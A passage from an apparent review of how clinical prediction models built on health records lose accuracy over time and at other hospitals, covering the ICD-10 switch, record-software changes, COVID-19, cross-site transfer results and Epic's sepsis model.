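A random split puts patients from every year in both the training and test sets. In MIMIC-IV, the training set then contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, so the model can learn that 428 and I50 both mean heart failure. A hospital training a model in September 2015 would have had no I50 codes to train it on. Studies that predict next-visit diagnoses still commonly split by patient and ignore dates, partly because real dates are hard to recover from the public databases.

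Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much testing on later years matters. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of each admission, but they obtained the real years under a special agreement. They gave models the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 first intensive-care stays of at least 36 hours, including 181 laboratory and bedside measurements. The models predicted death in intensive care and stays of more than three days.

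A random forest predicting death had an AUROC of 0.82 with a random split. Training it on all the years before each test year, as a hospital would have to, lowered its average AUROC to 0.76. The standard deviation was 0.02 across random splits but 0.13 across test years, so in some years the model was far worse than its average.

They also tried training on 2001–2002 only, which corresponds to a hospital that never updates its model, and training on just the previous year, which corresponds to one that rebuilds its model every year. A published test should make clear which schedule it imitates, because a model retrained every year has less time to become outdated.

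### New record software in 2008

Models tested on MIMIC-III performed worse from 2008, when the hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new system gave every measurement a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. For a model trained on the old items, the heart-rate column was now blank, and the new readings were in columns it had never used.

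Nestor and colleagues compared these raw items with a version in which clinical experts had sorted all 181 into 68 groups. One group combined heart rate from both systems, and another combined blood sugar measured from a finger prick, serum and whole blood. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death, with each model trained on all earlier years. The drop is measured from 2003, the first test year, to the worst year after it.

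| Model | Average, raw items | Average, grouped | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network built for missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping reduced the largest drop for every model. For stays of more than three days, it cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Logistic regression seems fairly robust on raw items, but its average was only 0.64, so it could not drop much further.

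Yearly retraining did not solve the problem quickly, because in 2009 nearly all the training data still came from the old system. Most models trained on raw items performed poorly for years, and only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Automatic substitutes for the experts' groups did less well than the groups themselves. Compressing the items statistically gave worse results than leaving them raw, and grouping them by the medical terms in their names helped logistic regression and GRU-D but not the other two models. The experts' table works best, but someone has to write a new one for each record system.

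With grouped inputs, the models also scored nearly as well in 2003 as in 2012, although the training data grew tenfold in between. Predicting death from a day of measurements evidently doesn't take much data. A model that must learn thousands of diagnosis codes needs far more, and might take longer to recover from a change of software than any model in this study.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, used data from the same hospital to test whether the frequency and timing of measurements still help predict death years later. Some models use this information as well as the results because staff tend to watch sicker patients more closely, but these habits differ between hospitals and can change over the years. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III and tested them on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients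 admitted in 2013 or later. Frequency and timing still improved predictions at this hospital. AUROC for death in hospital was 0.849 with mainly the latest value of each measurement, 0.870 with trends added, and 0.876 with frequency and timing added as well.

Pike also simulated a sudden change in measurement habits, using patients from other hospitals. He removed all measurements from the last 12 hours before the prediction and compared this with removing the same number at random. Log loss, the cross-entropy on test patients, rose by 0.007 for the model that used values and trends, and by 0.032 for the model that also used frequency and timing. A tester who expects staff to change how often they take measurements should test a version of the model without frequency and timing inputs.

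### New codes in October 2015

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, tested diagnosis prediction across the switch to ICD-10, using US insurance claims from about 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease. The task was to predict a diagnosis of heart failure or stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. They matched each case to a similar patient without that diagnosis. They trained a neural network on predictions dated up to the end of 2013 and plotted its AUROC month by month. The AUROC declined slowly until September 2015, then fell quickly from October to December as ICD-10 came into use.

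The fall happened even though Lee and colleagues had converted every ICD-9 code to ICD-10 with the official tables and cut all codes to three characters. Conversion matches the codes but doesn't ensure that coders use them equally often. After the switch, codes for chronic ischaemic heart disease, general examinations and dependence on medical machines became at least roughly twice as common in this population. Chronic heart disease can't double in a few months, so most of that change must come from coding. Lee and colleagues also cite an estimate that 27% of diagnosis codes have complex matches between the two versions and 3% have none.

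The speed of the fall is a little surprising, because patients assessed in October 2015 had histories almost entirely in ICD-9, and one would expect performance to fall gradually over the following year. The network may have relied heavily on the latest visits. The monthly figures are also imprecise. For heart failure 360 days ahead, the last three months of 2015 had only 1,706 patients, so one month's AUROC would have a 95% interval of about ±0.045.

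Models trained on data from before the switch did poorly on data from 2016 and later. When predicting heart failure 360 days ahead, six networks were 53–54% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the switch, because predicting a year ahead is also difficult. The same networks reached 62–64% at 90 days.

A network trained only on the three months after the switch did even worse than one trained on patients from before it, with more weight on those who resembled the new patients. Their AUROCs for predicting heart failure 360 days ahead were 0.582 and 0.660, respectively. The earlier data covered 26,408 patients, about 15 times as many. A tester therefore can't use a model trained on the new codes to estimate the best achievable score soon after a coding change. That model will have too little data to perform well, and comparing the old model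 with it will make the old model look better than it is.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a similar break in MIMIC-IV. They predicted death in hospital from a patient's characteristics and the diagnosis and procedure codes of the same admission. They trained a model on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year, giving 144 scores. The scores were best when the training and test years were both before the switch or both after it.

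They had already merged the codes into broad chapters shared by both versions. Even so, imaging procedures and the chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings became more common at the switch, while circulatory diseases became less common. The death rate hardly changed, so a change in the outcome probably did not cause the break.

The break appears around 2014, but its exact position is less certain. Fernández-Narro and colleagues had to estimate the year of each admission, with a possible error of a year either way. They acknowledge that this could make the break look sharper than it was, but their main conclusions held when they used the original three-year groups. Differences in yearly sample size may also have contributed to the break. They report an average of 35,781 patients a year, which over 12 years is more than their total of 239,246 admissions, so at least one figure is wrong.

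A model that doesn't use diagnosis codes should be less sensitive to the switch, and a test at the same hospital suggests this. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* used only age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results to predict death after 48 hours in intensive care. Its main model, trained on patients from 2008–2016, had an AUROC of 0.878 on held-out patients from those years and 0.900 on patients from 2017–2019. The study trained no model on the later patients for comparison, so they may have been easier to rank. Still, calibration also remained good, with an ECE of 0.010–0.015 in every period after an adjustment based only on the earlier years.

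Codes can't be removed from next-visit diagnosis models, because they are the labels as well as the inputs. In all three of these studies of the ICD-10 switch, the outcome was death or one disease, which staff record under both systems. A next-visit model predicts thousands of outcomes whose definitions may change on the same day, so the switch would probably reduce its accuracy more.

### Slow decline in English general practice

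*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) examined a slower change. The study used records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years. It compared BEHRT, the transformer described earlier, with three standard risk formulas (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN) and with random forests that used the same inputs as the formulas.

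On a random split, BEHRT was far ahead, with AUROCs of 0.954 for heart failure, 0.957 for stroke and 0.951 for coronary heart disease. QRISK3, the best of the formulas, had 0.895, 0.874 and 0.838. Li and colleagues then trained every model on patients whose predictions dated from 2000 or earlier, and tested it on each year up to 2010. Discrimination fell for all the models as the test year got further from the training period, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. The drop was larger for BEHRT and the random forests than for the formulas, but BEHRT still had the best discrimination in every year.

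BEHRT stayed the best calibrated, followed by QRISK3, which was unreliable for patients at high risk. All the models performed worst on heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially over the period. Blood pressure and smoking changed, but most other inputs hardly did, so Li and colleagues suspect that the link between patients' histories and later disease also changed.

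Nestor and colleagues cite a comparable result for hospital-acquired kidney injury, in which models largely kept their discrimination over nine years while their calibration got worse. A test on later years that reports only AUROC, a measure of discrimination, can therefore miss most of the deterioration.

Li and colleagues also tried updating the models every year. AUROC then stayed within 2% for all three diseases, but calibration barely improved. They conclude that updating can correct for a changed link between history and disease, but not for a change in how common the disease is.

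The delay before outcomes were known in their test may be a simpler explanation. A five-year prediction made in 2001 can't be checked until 2006, so the newest training data always came from more than five years before the test data. An "updated" model therefore learned an incidence that was already out of date. In next-visit prediction, the outcome is usually known sooner, so yearly updates might improve calibration more than they did here.

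Li and colleagues excluded people who left the practice or died within five years without getting the disease. A clinic could not do the same, because nobody knows in advance who these people will be. This exclusion gave all the models the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Sepsis prediction aged faster than predictions of death

Results can differ greatly between outcomes, even with the same model and the same years. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the three-year groups in MIMIC-IV to test four predictions, each made four hours after a patient entered intensive care. The outcomes were death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, being put on a ventilator within a day, and sepsis within a week. They trained neural networks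 on data from 2008–2010, tested them on each later group, and compared them with networks trained on that group.

AUROC dropped most for sepsis in 2017–2019, by 0.090 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). Predictions of long stays also became noticeably less accurate in later years. Performance changed much less for death and ventilation, and for these two outcomes a network trained on data from 2008–2016 sometimes did as well as one trained on data from 2017–2019.

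To show how the drop in sepsis prediction performance would affect a ward, Guo and colleagues calculated the results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if an alarm sounds whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (among 89) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
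| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model misses one more patient and raises seven more false alarms than its developers would have expected. Adding data up to 2016 reduces the missed cases to three. The model with the added data misses fewer patients than the newest model but raises six more false alarms, so these counts alone don't show which of the two is better.

Guo and colleagues did not investigate why performance declined fastest for sepsis. One possible reason is that the definition of sepsis relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a change in ordering habits changes who counts as a case, which does not happen with death. The switch to ICD-10 may also have contributed, because the inputs included past diagnoses.

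Diagnosis codes also depend on what staff choose to test for and record, so in this respect they are probably more like sepsis than death. Performance is likely to decline at different rates for different diagnoses, so a tester should report the decline separately for each important one.

### COVID-19 and the years after

The largest test that spans the pandemic examined the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) checked the scores of 7.2 million veterans, calculated each December from 2016 to 2020 with a formula fitted to 2016 data. Staff treat the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk. The table tracks that group, with sensitivity worked out from the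 study's counts.

| Score from December | Veterans with the outcome | Sensitivity | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between 2016 and 2020, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms rose by about 18,300. AUROC was stable, but the predicted risks became inaccurate for the veterans at highest risk.

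Precision fell almost entirely because the outcome became rarer. The score always flags 10% of veterans, so precision equals sensitivity times the outcome rate, divided by 10%. With the 2016 sensitivity and the 2020 outcome rate, precision would be 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. The score flagged the same share of the veterans who went on to be hospitalized or die, but fewer veterans had either outcome.

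The timing also makes COVID-19 a less obvious cause than Kolla and colleagues suggest. The larger drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The outcome period for the 2019 score ended in March 2020, so most of it came before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals. The study compares 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither comparison includes this drop.

The pandemic changed the inputs. Most of the large changes between 2019 and 2020 were in laboratory results, vital signs and the use of care, such as office visits, telephone appointments and hospital stays. The frequencies of diagnoses and drugs stayed close to their 2016 levels. This is mildly encouraging for models that use only coded histories, although the patients who receive a code can change even when its frequency doesn't.

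Smaller tests had mixed results. In intensive care in Boston, the model based on vital signs and laboratory results had an AUROC of 0.900 for patients from 2017–2019 and 0.896 for those from 2020–2022, even though the death rate rose from 12.7% to 15.1%. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* (2026) predicted infections caught in rehabilitation wards. A model trained on data from 2018–2019 had a stable AUROC of about 0.708 in 2020–2025, and neither the infection rate nor the main inputs changed significantly.

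*Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* (2026) followed 1,618 COVID-19 patients in Barcelona through three waves. The model's AUROC for death within 45 days was 0.837, 0.825 and 0.789 in successive waves, and these differences could be due to chance. But its average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5% while about 20% of patients died in every wave, so it went from underpredicting deaths to overpredicting them.

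Scoring a model over short periods can reveal a temporary dip that yearly averages would hide. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) tested a system that identifies self-harm from the notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. Its developers built it on notes from 2012–2017. Sensitivity was 0.79 on test patients from those years and 0.76 over 2018–2021, which looks like a slight decline as the system aged. Quarterly scores showed that sensitivity dipped around the first half of 2020.

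Studies that train models on patients seen before the pandemic and test them on patients seen afterwards often compare two quite different services. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* (Güneysu and Benk Ayaz, 2026) trained models on 447 children referred to a Turkish hospital's psychiatrists in 2013–2019 and tested them on 209 referred in 2022–2025. The models predicted six decisions by the psychiatrists, not diagnoses. AUROC was only 0.532 for psychosocial care and 0.587 for ordering further assessment, though some other decisions were easier to predict. The mix of referring departments had changed substantially, so the pandemic is only one of several possible reasons for the weak results.

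The largest recent fall in performance also has the weakest evidence. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports an AUROC of 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data and 0.586 on 2024 data. By 2024, the share of infections resistant to all the usual drugs had halved from 76% to 38%. The 2024 test had only 60 cases, and the 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.468 to 0.695. The upper end is still well below 0.924, so the fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

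## Testing at other hospitals and in other countries

When a model moves to another hospital, the patients, coders, laboratories and record software all change at once. A move abroad usually changes the coding system as well. Tests at other sites are the most relevant to a hospital buying a model, but their results are the hardest to explain. The most detailed evidence comes from intensive care, where models predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. A few recent studies have taken models that predict a wide range of diagnoses and tested them elsewhere.

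### Choosing a design

In the simplest design, the tester trains a model at one hospital and tests it at another. Testing in both directions is worthwhile because a model trained at hospital A may work well at B while one trained at B fails at A. With several hospitals, the tester can fill in a table with a row for each training hospital and a column for each test hospital. The diagonal holds each model's score at its own hospital, which is also the target-trained score against which to judge the other models in that column.

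A leave-one-hospital-out test trains a model on every hospital but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each hospital. It imitates a vendor that builds a model from its customers' records and sells it to a new customer. The tester also has to keep the held-out hospital's patients out of the training data, because some of them may have records from other hospitals. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models on 118 million patients from an Epic database that covers 310 health systems and merges each person's records from all of them. Testing on randomly held-out patients from such a database doesn't test a model on a new hospital. Holding out one health system would, but only if the tester also removed its patients' visits to the other 309 from the training data.

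A frozen-model test runs a finished model at a new site without changing its weights, code list or thresholds. Some studies instead train a model abroad and then continue training it on local patients. That design tests whether foreign records are useful, and a good result doesn't mean the foreign model would have worked without the local training.

### Making the records comparable

Harmonisation means giving two hospitals' records the same codes, units and outcome definitions. Without it, a test may mostly measure differences in formatting. For example, many European laboratories report creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in micromoles per litre, while US laboratories use milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1.0 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L, so a US model given unconverted European values would treat nearly every patient as having severe kidney failure.

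Harmonisation can also remove a real difference between patient populations. Suppose creatinine averages 1.0 at the source hospital and 1.6 at the target hospital because the target's patients have worse kidney function. If the tester rescales each hospital's values separately to an average of zero, the average patient looks the same at both. Rescaling the target's values with the source's average and spread preserves the difference.

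Errors in outcome definitions can do more damage than errors in units because they are less obvious. Rockenschaub and colleagues used intensive-care data from four databases and counted antibiotics as a sign of infection only if treatment lasted at least three days. Under this rule, 6.6% of stays in their Swiss database had sepsis. An earlier study of the same database had found a rate as high as 37%, and Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the three-day rule explains the difference. They also dropped 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals from the sepsis task because these had no recorded cases. This was sensible because the hospitals probably had cases that weren't recorded, but it limits the test to hospitals with better records.

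A shared definition may also miss more cases in one place than in another. Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, moved models from Taiwanese insurance records to US hospital data. To define death within 90 days the same way in both countries, Zhang counted a death only if the patient's next hospital admission recorded it, so a patient who dies at home after discharge counts as a survivor. If dying at home is more common in one country, the definition misses more deaths there.

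Models that read free text may also face a different language when tested in another country. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) tested an AI agent that diagnoses a patient's current illness on 293 cases from a Chinese hospital, after the agent had built up experience on MIMIC cases. The researchers rearranged the Chinese records into the MIMIC format and translated them into English, but also ran the agent on the Chinese text. Comparing the two results is an easy way to find out how much the translation matters.

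### Kidney injury in four databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues provide the most complete table of results for models trained at one site and tested at another. They used 311,400 intensive-care stays from Amsterdam, a Swiss hospital, Boston (MIMIC-IV) and the eICU database. The inputs were age, sex, height, weight and 48 bedside and laboratory measurements, with no diagnosis codes, drugs or procedures. At every hour of a stay, the models predicted whether kidney injury would begin within six hours. The table gives AUROC for a recurrent network.

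| Trained on | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| Switzerland | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| Boston | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| The three other databases | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| All four databases | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.873 |

Rockenschaub and colleagues give 0.210 as the largest drop, for the Amsterdam model in eICU, but their results show that the same model fell by 0.240 in Switzerland. When each model is instead compared with a local one, the Swiss model does worst. It scored 0.235 below the local model in both eICU and Boston, although it fell by only about 0.19 from its score in Switzerland.

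The Boston model did as well in Amsterdam as Amsterdam's own model, but in Boston the Amsterdam model scored 0.110 below the local one. Boston had far more cases of kidney injury to train on (27,509 stays against 3,776), but a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the Amsterdam model scored 0.885 at its own hospital. The mix of patients may matter more. About 72% of Amsterdam's admissions were surgical, while 65% of Boston's were medical. Boston still had more surgical stays than Amsterdam had stays in total, but Amsterdam had only about 4,100 medical stays. The Boston model therefore probably trained on many patients like Amsterdam's, while the Amsterdam model trained on few like Boston's.

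Models transferred unusually poorly both to and from the Swiss data. Those trained elsewhere scored no higher than 0.709 there, compared with 0.826 for a local model, and the Swiss model did badly everywhere else. One possible reason is that "kidney injury" means something slightly different in the Swiss data. The definition depends partly on hourly urine output. The Swiss database records this rate directly, but Rockenschaub and colleagues had to calculate it for the other three databases from volumes and the time between measurements. They did not test whether this difference affected the scores.

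The results for other outcomes also suggest that differing definitions are part of the problem. The largest deficit against a local model was 0.126 for death in intensive care, the outcome whose definition can vary least, compared with 0.159 for sepsis and 0.235 for kidney injury.

### Why the sepsis model looked stable

Only the eICU sepsis model seemed to improve when moved to Boston, from 0.749 to 0.769, although a local model reached 0.824. The full results help explain why. The figures given here are for the recurrent network, so they differ slightly from those above.

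| Trained on | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.673 |
| Switzerland | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
| eICU | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| Boston | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.697 | 0.816 |
| The three other databases | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |
| All four databases | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.744 | 0.831 |

Every model in the table scored between 0.023 and 0.119 higher in Boston than in eICU, wherever it was trained. Sepsis is evidently easier to predict in the Boston data. Cleaner labels could be one reason, because the eICU label relies on antibiotics without a microbiological culture. The easier test hid the performance that the eICU model lost by being moved to Boston.

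A tester with only two databases can run a smaller version of this check. If the Boston model also does better in Boston than in eICU, as it does here by 0.119, Boston may be the easier test for any model.

### What pooling hospitals achieves

Models trained on the three other databases together beat the best model trained on a single outside database in all four places for sepsis, but did worse than it in all four for kidney injury.

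A hospital usually can't know in advance which outside source will suit it best, so the best single source is a demanding comparison. For kidney injury in eICU, the single sources ranged from 0.640 to 0.842, and the pooled model scored 0.804. Pooling gave up some performance to avoid a very bad choice. It might have given up less with different weights. The study's formula for pooled training gives each database equal weight, so the Swiss data, which transferred worst, counted as much as the much larger US datasets. (Five training methods designed for unseen hospitals did not consistently beat this ordinary pooling.)

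The last row of the sepsis table also shows that a target-trained model can set too low a standard. Amsterdam had only 764 stays with sepsis, and its own model scored 0.753, just 0.011 above the pooled model from elsewhere (0.742). A model trained on all four databases scored 0.808 on the same patients, so the pooled model was at least 0.066 below what was achievable.

Rockenschaub and colleagues think two earlier studies found little loss between eICU's regions because eICU is so varied. The training data include so many hospitals that almost any test hospital probably resembles at least one of them. The resemblance may not extend to diagnosis coding, though, since Hu and colleagues found a 15% gap between regions.

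### Calibration at a new site

Pooled models often overestimated risk at new sites, even though Rockenschaub and colleagues had adjusted each model's probabilities on held-out patients from its training databases. The adjustment worked reasonably well within those databases.

Different outcome rates could produce such an error by themselves, as in the flu-winter example. Among the stays used to predict death, 5.5% of eICU patients died, compared with 8.7% of patients in the other three databases combined. If only the death rate differed, Bayes' rule would multiply each patient's odds of death by (0.055/0.945) / (0.087/0.913) = 0.61, so a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a real risk of about 13%. A tester can check for this in minutes by comparing the average prediction with the observed rate at the new site, and an AUROC from another hospital doesn't make that check unnecessary.

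### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on UK Biobank data and tested it on Danish data without retraining, in one of the largest such tests of diagnosis prediction. The model computes a daily rate λ_i for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The probability that disease i comes next is λ_i divided by the sum of all the rates, and the probability of getting it within a year is 1 − exp(−365 λ_i). For example, a rate of 0.0001 per day means a 3.6% risk over a year.

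The Danish data came from national registers, mainly of hospital admissions. Shmatko and colleagues kept only each person's first diagnosis of a disease, shortened the codes to three characters, converted diagnoses made before 1995 from ICD-8 and removed codes that UK Biobank didn't have. The registers have no data on weight, smoking or drinking, which the model normally uses, so these inputs were missing for everyone.

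The test covered 1.93 million people aged 50–80 at the start of 2016. The model predicted from their records up to that date, and the researchers scored it on new diagnoses in 2017. Skipping 2016 excluded diagnoses that were already under way. The UK test had the same one-year gap, with predictions from July 2020 and diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022.

Average AUROC was 0.69 in the UK and 0.67 in Denmark. The paper also gives an average of 0.76 for UK participants kept out of training, but that figure is for predicting the next diagnosis, with no gap. Comparing 0.76 with the Danish figure would make the loss look more than four times as large.

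Even the difference of 0.02 has several possible causes. The Danish histories lacked the lifestyle inputs, and their old codes had to be converted. The training data also included earlier records from most people in the UK test, which may have raised the UK score a little. Neither score shows how well a model trained on Danish records would have done.

The small average loss hides larger changes for individual diseases. Across diseases, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 in each country and a correlation of 0.76 between countries. The change from one country to the other therefore has a standard deviation of about

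0.09 × √(2 × (1 − 0.76)) = 0.062

If the changes follow a bell curve centred on −0.02, about one disease in ten lost more than 0.10, and more than a third had a higher score in Denmark. Some of this spread is due to chance, because the evaluation included diseases with as few as 25 cases. Diseases that family doctors usually diagnose are likely candidates for a real loss, because UK Biobank includes general-practice records and participants' own reports, while a hospital register misses many of these diagnoses or records them late.

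### What volunteers teach a model

UK Biobank's volunteers are more often white British than the general population, and on average more affluent and better educated. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and the data leave out anyone who died before they could join. This makes death look too rare at younger ages and also skews the rates of cancers and other diseases that often kill. Follow-up after age 80 is too limited for reliable predictions.

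How UK Biobank collected its records created another bias, which may matter more in Denmark. Only some participants have linked hospital records. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher in people with other hospital diagnoses. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

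Nearly every diagnosis in the Danish registers comes from a hospital, so the model may overestimate the risk of septicaemia for almost everyone with a medical history. The error would barely affect AUROC if it raised all of their risks by a similar factor. Comparing predicted and observed rates for each disease would show whether the model overestimates risk.

The follow-up *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such patterns before moving a model. The researchers trained a compact model inspired by Delphi-2M on 5.1 million first diagnoses from UK Biobank, split its internal activity into 7,712 components, and recorded when each became active. Many components corresponded to diseases or combinations of diseases, but some reflected how and when the data were recorded. The components that reflect recording are a reasonable place to look for problems at a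 new site, though only testing there can show whether they cause any.

### From Munich and Taiwan to the United States

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a bone-marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer, then tested it on MIMIC-IV without retraining. The model uses 10 to 30 days of blood tests to predict which of 162 diagnoses staff will newly record within about two years. The labels used the German version of ICD-10, so clinicians matched them to the US version by hand.

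| Predicted group of diagnoses | AUROC in Munich | AUROC in MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Myelodysplastic syndromes (bone-marrow disorders) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Lübberstedt and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in coding. This is plausible because doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from blood tests that the model also uses, while a code for a fungal infection depends on whether staff looked for the fungus and how they recorded it. But the Boston patients may also have different infections and treatments, and without a model trained on MIMIC-IV, it is unclear how predictable these diagnoses are there. The figure for bone-marrow disorders is especially uncertain because only 12 patients developed one.

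The transformer's advantage over decision trees disappeared in MIMIC-IV. In Munich, its AUROC averaged 0.734 across diagnoses, against 0.710 for trees that used summaries of the same blood tests. In MIMIC-IV, both averaged 0.626. The averages cover somewhat different sets of diagnoses.

Removing inputs that seem unnecessary where a model was developed may also make it perform worse elsewhere. Retraining without age or sex changed the typical AUROC by less than 0.005 in Munich, but lowered it by 0.013–0.014 in MIMIC-IV and by 0.024–0.029 in a US myeloma registry that lacked some kidney measurements.

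Zhang first trained models on records of almost 4 million people in Taiwan from 1996 to 2013, then continued training them on US patients. In MIMIC-IV, average precision for predicting death within 90 days was 0.503 without pretraining, 0.569 with pretraining on Taiwanese data and 0.593 with the same kind of pretraining on MIMIC-IV itself. Pretraining on Taiwanese data gave nearly three quarters of the improvement that pretraining on MIMIC-IV did, although it used far more records.

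Zhang tested the prediction of new diagnoses on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of US patient records. Zhang compared the average precision with the best published results, both with only 16 labelled examples per class and with all the training data.

| Outcome | Taiwanese model, 16 examples | Best published, 16 examples | Taiwanese model, all data | Best published, all data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
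| Heart attack | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.184 |
| High blood pressure | 0.266 | 0.224 | 0.295 | 0.258 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.305 | 0.472 |
| Lupus | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.179 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.138 | 0.324 |

The Taiwanese models did better on all five diseases tested (the fifth was high cholesterol) when there were few local examples, but fell well behind on pancreatic cancer and lupus when all the data was used. Zhang suggests that disease depends on biology that the two countries share, while admission to intensive care depends on local beds and practices. The comparison doesn't test this explanation cleanly, because the Taiwanese models had also been trained on many labelled cases of each outcome in Taiwan and the published models had not. Zhang also had to match many US codes to the Taiwanese vocabulary by the similarity of their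 descriptions. Several US codes could be mapped to one Taiwanese code, which would erase distinctions that a local model can use.

### Epic's sepsis model in use

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it widely. The model predicts the onset of sepsis during a hospital visit rather than a list of future diagnoses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Epic had developed it on data from 2013–2015. In a test at the University of Michigan on data from 2018–2019, the model performed below expectations and produced many false alarms (cited in Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*). Both the hospital and the years had changed, so the result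 doesn't show which was responsible. Across outside tests, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outside researchers. Epic and the outside researchers used different definitions of sepsis. The model's inputs also included whether a patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so this input can make a model more accurate without telling them anything new.

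Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each customer can tune the model using data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83–0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. For comparison, they set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

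| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median length of visits without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

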